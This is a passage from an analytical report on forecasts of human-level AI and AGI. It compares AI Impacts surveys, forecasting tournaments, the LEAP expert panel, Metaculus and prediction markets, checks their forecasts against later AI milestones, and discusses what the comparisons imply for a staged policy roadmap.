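The choice between mean and median depends on how much weight to give a minority of respondents. When the 2023 survey asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%, because at least 15% of respondents gave a chance of 50% or more. The median gives those high answers little weight. Adamczewski chose the median partly for convenience and has very low confidence that it is better. The mean seems safer for a government deciding whether to insure against an early arrival, since the minority could be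 right.

Neither method shows how much researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's merged analysis, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The three pairs in step 1 come from two forms of the question. Half the respondents get fixed probabilities and estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get fixed years and estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled view would give answers that fit the same curve in either form.

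The fixed-years form produces later dates than the fixed-probabilities form. In 2023, the forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 34 years away (2057) with the fixed-years form and 17 years away (2040, just inside the fifteen-year horizon) with the fixed-probabilities form. The job of retail salesperson shows the same effect. Asked about 2043, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that the job would be automated by then. Among others who were asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

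In his Asterisk magazine essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander suggests that most respondents had no settled view and made one up on the spot. Many of them work on narrow problems, such as helping robot arms assemble cars, and may never have thought about human-level AI in these terms. When people answer this way, small changes in wording can have big effects. If a question lists years starting ten years out, respondents may also infer that earlier dates are unreasonable.

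The same weakness probably contributes to the gap between HLMI and full automation, which was still 56 years in December 2024. But it can't explain why the forecast dates have moved closer, because AI Impacts has used both forms of the question throughout. The two forms together put HLMI 37 years away in 2022, and in 2023 even the form that tends to produce later dates gave a shorter time. The shift toward earlier dates is therefore better supported than any of the dates themselves.

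### Which milestones came early and which came late

Nobody can check the HLMI dates yet, but the surveys also covered narrower tasks, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Alexander graded 32 of them in 2023. The table shows eight, with the theorem row updated.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
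| Sort previously unseen objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
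| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander judged the 2016 forecasts "just right". Six of the dates were too early and six too late, and only the one for Angry Birds fell outside the experts' 90% range. This favourable assessment looks weaker now. In 2023 AI had not yet reached the theorem milestone, which was forecast for 2066, so that forecast did not count against the experts. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by October 2026, which makes the forecast about forty years too late.

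The even split also depends on two doubtful grades. In scoring the 2016 survey, Alexander counted transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video as achieved ahead of schedule. The table for the 2022 survey lists both as not yet achieved. Without them, only four milestones count as early.

The 2022 forecasts did badly even in Alexander's essay. Nine milestones arrived earlier than expected, eight of them outside the 90% range, and none arrived on time or late. AI had already reached some of them before the survey began. Respondents expected an AI poker champion in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had already beaten top professionals in 2019. Those questions may have confused people who assumed the survey asked only about the future. But about three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT met five more milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

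Alexander explains the contrast by suggesting that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. If AI succeeds in 2023, a forecast of "about six years" looks prescient when made in 2016 but foolish when repeated in 2022. The data partly support this. The surveys were six years apart, and the typical milestone's predicted date slipped by three years, when it would have slipped by six if respondents had simply repeated the same number of years. Accurate forecasts in one survey are therefore weak evidence that the next survey's forecasts will be accurate.

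The errors also differed by type of task. AI generally reached language and mathematics milestones earlier than respondents had forecast. It was late on laundry and on several video games, including StarCraft, which respondents in 2016 had expected it to master by 2020. Shifting every forecast by the same number of years would improve some and make others worse.

### The mathematics problem expected in 2054

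The 2054 forecast for mathematics, from the December 2024 wave of this survey, was the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem "like a Millennium problem", in Todd's paraphrase. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize since 2000. The one that OpenAI's agents solved in September 2026 concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

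The researchers had expected the milestone to take about 29 years, but it took 21 months. The error may be even larger, because in the 2023 survey a task counted as feasible once a top lab could do it within a year if it chose to. If the same rule applied in 2024, the milestone had arguably arrived by September 2025.

Human help with the proofs does not make the forecast accurate. Alpöge guided the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, but the mathematicians who coordinated the Navier–Stokes agents did not contribute as subject experts. Other forecasts also allowed for an earlier date. Even the most sceptical quarter of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 30% chance by 2040, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), though that question also counted substantial help from AI.

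The same correction does not work for HLMI. The mathematics result arrived after about 6% of the forecast wait. Researchers gave 18 years for HLMI, and 6% of that is about 13 months, which would have put HLMI in January 2026, but it did not arrive then.

It fails because HLMI requires every task, so the slowest task sets the date:

HLMI date = the latest of the dates for all individual tasks

Reaching a mathematics milestone sooner than forecast brings high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) forward only if mathematics was holding it back. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected mathematics to be among the milestones that would take AI longest to reach, along with surgery and installing the wiring in a house. AI has since reached the mathematics milestone, but it still can't wire a house.

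Researchers also expected AI to do every task by 2042, twelve years before they expected it to solve a famous mathematics problem. Both dates could be right, because a machine better than every mathematician might still fail at a problem that none of them has solved. A simpler explanation is that few respondents compared the two answers. Most could not have, because in 2023 each respondent saw only four of the 39 narrow tasks. An HLMI date produced this way is not built up from careful estimates for individual tasks, so correcting the estimate for one task doesn't tell us how the HLMI date should change.

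The mathematics result should bring HLMI forward more if AI that excels at research also speeds up robotics and other slow areas. In 2023 the median respondent gave roughly even odds to the argument that AI doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. With such a speedup, the wiring might not take much longer than the mathematics, but otherwise physical work could delay HLMI for decades after AI has overtaken the best mathematicians.

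There is also some doubt about how much of a mathematician's job AI has mastered. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reported that twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, wrote in September 2026 that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. An AI company might not care about the difference if the proofs are correct. It would matter more in research where answers are harder to check.

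Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later, so recent accuracy does not settle which HLMI dates to believe either. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores while disagreeing about later progress.

The mathematics error matters most for stages that depend on purely cognitive work. AI could replace a company's researchers before it can do the physical work of electricians and surgeons, but the 2042 date accounts for both. A government that used it to schedule rules for automated research would therefore be relying on a forecast that covers much more than research. Researchers' forecasts for language and mathematics, which are closer to the work such rules would cover, have tended to be too late.

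The December 2024 answers also predate almost two years of progress. A small poll gives some idea of opinion since then. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, with no physical work required. About 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, which together is two-thirds of the sample. But 52% also said that reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must think the breakthrough will come within five years or has already happened.

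## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Forecasting tournaments reward accurate forecasts and publish scores, whereas surveys don't reward accuracy and few respondents learn how they did. Expert panels question the same people every month, so we can also see whether they change their minds.

### The 2022 tournament

Tournaments work best on questions that resolve soon. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out that forecasters of long-run catastrophes wait too long for feedback, and that good short-run substitutes are hard to find. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in past tournaments, mostly on geopolitics) and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According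 to the institute's series of posts, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of deliberation. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, which the institute analysed in a report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what AI went on to do:

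| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much less progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The four outcomes aren't independent tests, because they all depended on language models, and one surprise about those models could account for every row. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

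The experts' lead on AI questions may also be partly due to a general optimism about technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The climate experts were presumably not the same people as the AI experts, but expecting more progress made forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

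Superforecasters had been too cautious about AI before. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated benchmark scores by the widest margins. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters kept guessing too low. They may have been expecting little change or a steady trend, a habit that works well on other questions. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a formula that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy greatly, but the median still did not beat the trend formula.

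The tournament has so far given no support to Sarma and colleagues' hope that short-term records will show whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. This result concerns risk, so accuracy might still be related to beliefs about AGI dates. A weak relationship would also be easy to miss with only 38 questions, many of them not about AI.

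One unresolved question is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Both groups would score poorly if he does, with Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.83 respectively, and there would be little difference between them if he doesn't, since both would score under 0.01.

### What the expert panel forecasts

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that it plans to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so their answers are more considered than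 those in most surveys.

The panel's AGI date comes from its eighth wave, which ran in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
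- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The question resolves when more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert's forecast was a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

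So 2050 is not the year by which these experts think AGI is as likely as not. It leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century:

chance of AGI by 2050 = 80% × 50% = 40%

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 if the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. The same method gives 20% by 2039 and about 24% by the end of the fifteen-year horizon. These figures are rough because multiplying the medians of two answers doesn't give exactly the median expert's view.

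The researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey put HLMI in 2042. The panel's AGI should be easier to reach by definition, because HLMI covers physical work and every task. Waiting for a commercial product and a majority vote could add a few years to the panel's date, but the gap between the two forecasts probably has more to do with who answered and how each question was asked.

Another question in the same wave comes closer to transformative AI. It uses the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", for which Murphy and colleagues give the Industrial Revolution as an example, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of being at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of being at level 10. Together,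 these give a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as the Industrial Revolution, up from 32% in the first wave.

The panel therefore rates transformative AI by 2040 as more likely than AGI by 2039. Part of the difference is statistical, because a few very high answers can raise an average but hardly affect a median. It is also quite possible for AI to transform the economy while failing the AGI test in a few occupations. In that case, a roadmap that uses AGI as the trigger for its last stage would start that stage too late.

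The Forecasting Research Institute's summaries of the next two waves give no newer AGI date, but both are relevant to a staged roadmap. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because the company had already released the models.

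The tenth wave, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, asked about economic growth under a "rapid" scenario for AI progress up to 2030, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert still expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% recently, and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. These experts evidently expect AI's capabilities to take a long time to affect the economy, or expect the effect to be limited.

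### The dispute over a 23% chance

The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists, at the end of 2030, would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best match for AI progress. The panel's first report presented the answers as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030 and a 28% chance of the slow one. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

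The forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through what the mix-up does to the numbers. Adapting one of titotal's examples, suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% will choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should expect is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

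If she reports the most likely result, she will answer 20%. The institute's scoring rule favours 36%, but few people will do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. Some probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, as one superforecaster admitted doing. Nobody can tell which of these questions the average of 23% reflects.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". The mistake affected one of 18 questions. The institute defended asking about the panel's vote on the grounds that researchers can score a vote in 2030 but not a private opinion about whether progress was rapid. titotal acknowledged this advantage but suggested asking for a plain probability as well.

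The later AGI question is better because experts estimate the probability of a majority rather than the size of a vote. Their answers still combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. An expert who expects AGI in 2040, but expects colleagues to take five more years to admit it, should answer 2045.

Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, such as household robots that load dishwashers and AI that can do half of all freelance programming jobs lasting about eight hours. Respondents might treat the slowest option as a minimum. One of the report's authors replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The scenario has since proved too slow on one point. It had humans still making almost all scientific breakthroughs at the end of 2030, but AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

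### The panel's record so far

Some of the panel's short-range forecasts can already be compared with outcomes, many of which Todd collected. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming. The METR time horizon here is the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

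| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR time horizon | Experts: 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
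| Share of work done with AI's help | Most panellists: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The panel's forecast was most clearly wrong on FrontierMath. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of a score of 90% or more by 2030, and AI passed that level about four years early. A government that had tied its licensing stage to a score of 75% and relied on the panel's forecast would have expected the stage to start in 2030, but it would have been triggered by September 2026.

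The programming result in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* is less reliable than it looks. A commenter there pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so AI as a whole improved less than a comparison of individual models suggests. Todd gives an even higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025. On either figure, AI reached the level experts forecast for 2030 within weeks of the forecast.

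The panel started from a METR time horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 and expected it to roughly double, to 3.4 hours, by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecast was still unresolved, but most of the growth that the panel expected over eight months had appeared in less than three weeks. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, earlier than the median expert, who said 2030.

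Panellists underestimated the share of work hours assisted by AI partly because the survey gave them a starting figure of 2% for late 2024. A later version of the research behind that figure gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. If that is right, the share grew by about two-fifths by the end of 2025, less than the doubling panellists had expected from 2%.

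Todd, who is also on the panel, made some of the same mistakes and gives two reasons. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose forecasts between the fast and slow trends. Todd had also been thinking in percentage points. On a typical benchmark, going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so scores seem to speed up once they rise above the lowest values.

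These five measures are a selection, and measures that can rise sharply are the most likely to make forecasts look too low. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected little change in GDP and employment so far.

### A better year for enthusiasts

Epoch AI scored a different group, 421 people who made forecasts about 2025 for the website AI Digest. Most were early in their careers, 73% had worked on or studied AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Some also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

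| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
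| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3%, so the last figure in that row may be out of date. The benchmark forecasts were good, and their ranges were about the right width. Todd's LEAP forecast for FrontierMath was 32% at the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. Most of the panel therefore expected a lower score at the end of 2026 than these enthusiasts had correctly forecast for the end of 2025.

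The near-perfect median for FrontierMath was partly luck, because two opposite errors cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it.

The worst forecast was for revenue, which respondents greatly underestimated. As with LEAP's question about work, the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. It put revenue at $4.7 billion, based partly on OpenAI's sales in August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure explains only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple and it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

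On the benchmarks, forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 scored −0.014 on average, and those who expected it later scored +0.059. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If there were no real difference between the groups, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time. Because 90% of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2040, the comparison provides very little evidence about people who expect it in 2070 or never.

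### Why benchmark forecasts and AGI dates come apart

A forecast of AGI combines a guess about benchmarks with a guess about what comes after them:

AGI date = date AI masters the benchmarks + lag between that and AGI

Suppose AI masters the benchmarks in 2026 and AGI arrives in 2036. Two invented forecasters had these views:

| | Benchmarks | Lag | AGI | Error on benchmarks | Error on AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
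| Ana | 2030 | 6 years | 2036 | 4 years too late | None |
| Ben | 2026 | 2 years | 2028 | None | 8 years too early |

Ana expected slower progress on benchmarks than occurred, but her AGI forecast was right because she also underestimated the lag between benchmark progress and AGI. Ben was right about everything that anyone could check in 2026. If AGI had arrived in 2028 instead, Ben would have been right about both, and Ana's AGI forecast would have been eight years too late. Each forecaster's 2026 record would be the same in either case.

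Forecasters disagree about the lag. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they infer from a high benchmark score. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. An AI could beat human experts on RE-Bench and still be unable to take over their research.

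In mathematics, AI moved quickly from solving hard problems with known answers to having new ideas. Todd had expected a larger gap between the two, and gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium ones by the end of 2027. LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. In September 2026, AI both scored 94% on FrontierMath and solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In the wider economy, customers are paying for AI sooner than even enthusiasts expected, but its effects on GDP and employment are still small.

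Now that AI has mastered the benchmarks four years early, Ana could keep her six-year lag between the benchmarks and AGI and move her AGI forecast to 2032. Or she could decide that the benchmarks were easier than she had thought, lengthen the lag to ten years and stay at 2036. Either choice is reasonable once, but if she lengthens the lag every time AI masters another benchmark, no benchmark result will ever change her forecast.

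LEAP's panellists have changed their minds a little. Among those who answered the question about AI's importance in both the first and eighth waves, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. But that question is about AI's impact, and as of its summary of the tenth wave, the institute had reported only one round of answers on the date of AGI. It was therefore not possible to compare dates and tell whether the panel had reacted more like the first Ana or the second.

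## The AGI date on Metaculus and other public platforms

LEAP had reported an AGI date only once, but the forecasting website Metaculus has kept a public record of its forecasters' date since 2020. The record shows how a large group of forecasters revises a date over several years.

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and update their forecast at any time. The site scores accuracy and tracks each person's performance, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. On a question about a date, each person enters a probability distribution over possible dates. Metaculus combines everyone's latest distribution into one, giving more weight to recent forecasts. It publishes the median and the quartiles, which are the dates by which the forecast probability reaches 25% and 75%.

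### What would count as AGI

Metaculus has two main AGI questions. The easier one began as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* and asks for a single system that can:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
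- match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test that uses images and audio as well as text, with judges instructed to try to expose the machine. The system must also have expert knowledge of many fields, solve hard programming problems, and be able to control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

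80,000 Hours argues that the harder definition is too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind other AI, and too loose because it doesn't require long independent projects or new scientific ideas. A system could therefore meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. As with HLMI, slow progress on robots could delay the date without making rules for automated research any less urgent.

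The easier question was still open in mid-2026, when the Metaculus median was September 2027. The median in spring 2023 was January 2026, so it moved 20 months later while AI beat most forecasts. The question's rules probably explain much of the delay. The question resolves when someone demonstrates a qualifying system or its developers credibly state that it qualifies, but an AI company has little to gain from entering its best model in an old chatbot contest. A model trained on much of the internet has probably also seen more than ten SAT exams, which would exceed the limit in the rules.

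### The median since 2020

The history below is for the harder question. The 2020 figure comes from 80,000 Hours, the 2022 and 2023 figures from The Decoder, and the March 2026 figure from a copy stored by Longterm Wiki. The October 2025 figure appeared beside the easier question, posted by Anthony (2020) and now called *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*. The other figures come from Metaculus' pages for the harder question.

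| Date of forecast | Median | Years ahead | 25% and 75% dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 | |
| Spring 2022 | Mid-2057 | 35 | |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | 8½ | |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 | October 2026, April 2038 |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | 7 | November 2027, December 2041 |
| End of October 2025 | June 2033 | 7½ | October 2028, June 2045 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6½ | |
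| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | 4½ | March 2028, October 2036 |

Most of the fall happened by spring 2023, and The Decoder attributes the last part of it to advances in language models. The date then moved 18 months earlier, shifted more than three years later during 2025, and had moved most of the way back by mid-2026. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* links the short forecasts of early 2025 to OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3. Scepticism followed later that year, but in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion.

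Despite those swings, the median forecast date in mid-2026 was only 11 months earlier than in spring 2023. The forecast time until AGI had fallen from eight and a half years to four and a half, mostly because time had passed. This differs from the old pattern, in which predictions of AGI stayed twenty years ahead.

If the chance that AGI has still not arrived shrinks at a steady rate after the median date, the mid-2026 Metaculus curve gives about a 56% chance of AGI by the end of the five-year horizon and 86% by the end of the fifteen-year one. LEAP's experts, asked at about the same time, gave roughly 24% for the longer period. LEAP's test is tougher on office work, which would make its forecast lower than Metaculus's, but it leaves out robotics, which would make it higher. The difference in forecasters probably matters too, since 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus attracts people who are unusually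 interested in AI.

Metaculus forecasters also estimated the gap between the easier milestone and superintelligence. In mid-2026 their median was 28 months, with quartiles of 8 months and nearly ten years. Counting 28 months from September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the harder question's median date for AGI. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the question about the gap, compared with about 1,900 for the AGI date. Still, the two forecasts are hard to reconcile unless robotics explains the later AGI date. On this forecast, three years of preparation begun at the easier milestone would more likely than not end after superintelligence arrived.

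Metaculus forecasters also expect large economic effects soon after AGI. Five years after it arrives, they expect the world economy to be growing by 7.4% a year and only 40% of Americans to have jobs, down from about 60% in recent years. About 30 people answered each question, so this is only weak evidence that Metaculus forecasters expect a short lag between AGI and transformative AI.

### Samotsvety and the betting markets

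In January 2023, eight members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an exceptionally good record, estimated when a machine would pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts (Samotsvety, 2023). The machine would pass if at least half the judges considered it more human than at least a third of the human contestants. The forecasters were told to follow the spirit of this definition rather than its exact wording.

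Samotsvety's definition of AGI omits Metaculus' robotics requirement, although 80,000 Hours lists the two definitions as the same. The omission should make Samotsvety's date earlier, but its average median was 2041, about ten years later than the Metaculus median a few months after Samotsvety's forecast. The eight individual medians ranged from 2034 to 2060.

Prediction markets produce probabilities from bets. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and sells for 44 cents, traders treat the event as about 44% likely. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows prices from Kalshi, an American exchange, and ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* shows a similar contract on Polymarket, a competitor. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* copies Metaculus' harder question, but traders on Manifold bet with play money.

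| Source | Date | What must happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | A machine passes the Turing test above | 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 |
| Kalshi | Spring 2026 | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
| Polymarket | June 2026 | OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI | 12% before 2027 |
| Manifold | Spring 2026 | Same as Metaculus' harder question | Average year 2036 |

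Kalshi and Polymarket traders are betting on an announcement of AGI by OpenAI, which could come early for publicity or late for legal reasons. AGI built by Google would not count. The Polymarket contract had also attracted only $78,000 of trading, so one rich enthusiast could have moved the price. Manifold's date looks later than Metaculus' partly because it is an average, which a few very late dates can pull up. Only 23 people had traded on it.

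### Testing the revisions

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, from a company that builds AI forecasters, states the rule behind the test: good Bayesians, people who update their beliefs by the laws of probability, shouldn't be able to predict which way they will update. Let p be the probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2040. Then:

p today = average of the possible values of p next year, weighted by how likely each is

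Suppose p is 50%, and there is a 60% chance of news that would raise it to 60%. Otherwise, p must fall to 35%, because 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 35% = 50%.

The rule does not apply to the median date. Take again a forecaster who gives AGI the same chance of arriving each year until it does, here 4%, and who never learns anything else:

| At the start of | Chance of AGI by the end of 2040 | Median |
|---|---|---|
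| 2021 | 56% | End of 2037 |
| 2026 | 46% | End of 2042 |
| 2031 | 34% | End of 2047 |

The median again stays the same distance ahead, while the probability falls. This doesn't break the rule, because the table covers only futures in which AGI has not arrived. In 2021 there was an 18.5% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2025, which would have raised the probability to 100%. Including that possibility gives 18.5% × 100% + 81.5% × 45.8% = 55.8%, the same as the 2021 forecast.

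So a year with neither AGI nor any other news should lower the probability a little and push the median later. Metaculus forecasters mostly went the other way. Their median in spring 2022 implies a chance below 50% by 2040, and by February 2025 the chance was above 75%. Assuming again that the remaining chance shrinks steadily after the median, the probability then moved like this:

| Date of forecast | Chance of AGI by the end of 2040 |
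|---|---|
| February 2025 | About 80% |
| End of October 2025 | About 68% |
| Mid-2026 | About 85% |

These three figures show no steady drift, but the swings are large. A rational forecaster's squared changes in probability, from the first forecast until the question is settled, should add up on average to p × (1 − p), where p is the starting probability. For a start at 80%, that is 0.16. The fall of 12 points and rise of 17 add up to 0.043, about a quarter of that total, in roughly a year and a half. This fits 80,000 Hours' view that sentiment swung noisily while AI became a bit more useful every month, but it doesn't prove overreaction, because a few big surprises could cause the same swings.

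The long fall before 2025 could be due to slow updating. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), the blogger thezvi made this complaint about the newest revisions. Many forecasters moved their dates after METR reported on the pace of progress inside Anthropic, but AI companies had already described that pace, and thezvi thought the forecasters should have moved months earlier. Samotsvety's revision may also have been partly overdue. The group had previously given AGI a 32% chance by late 2042, and one reason it gave for raising its forecasts was that it had had more time to think, which is not new information about AI.

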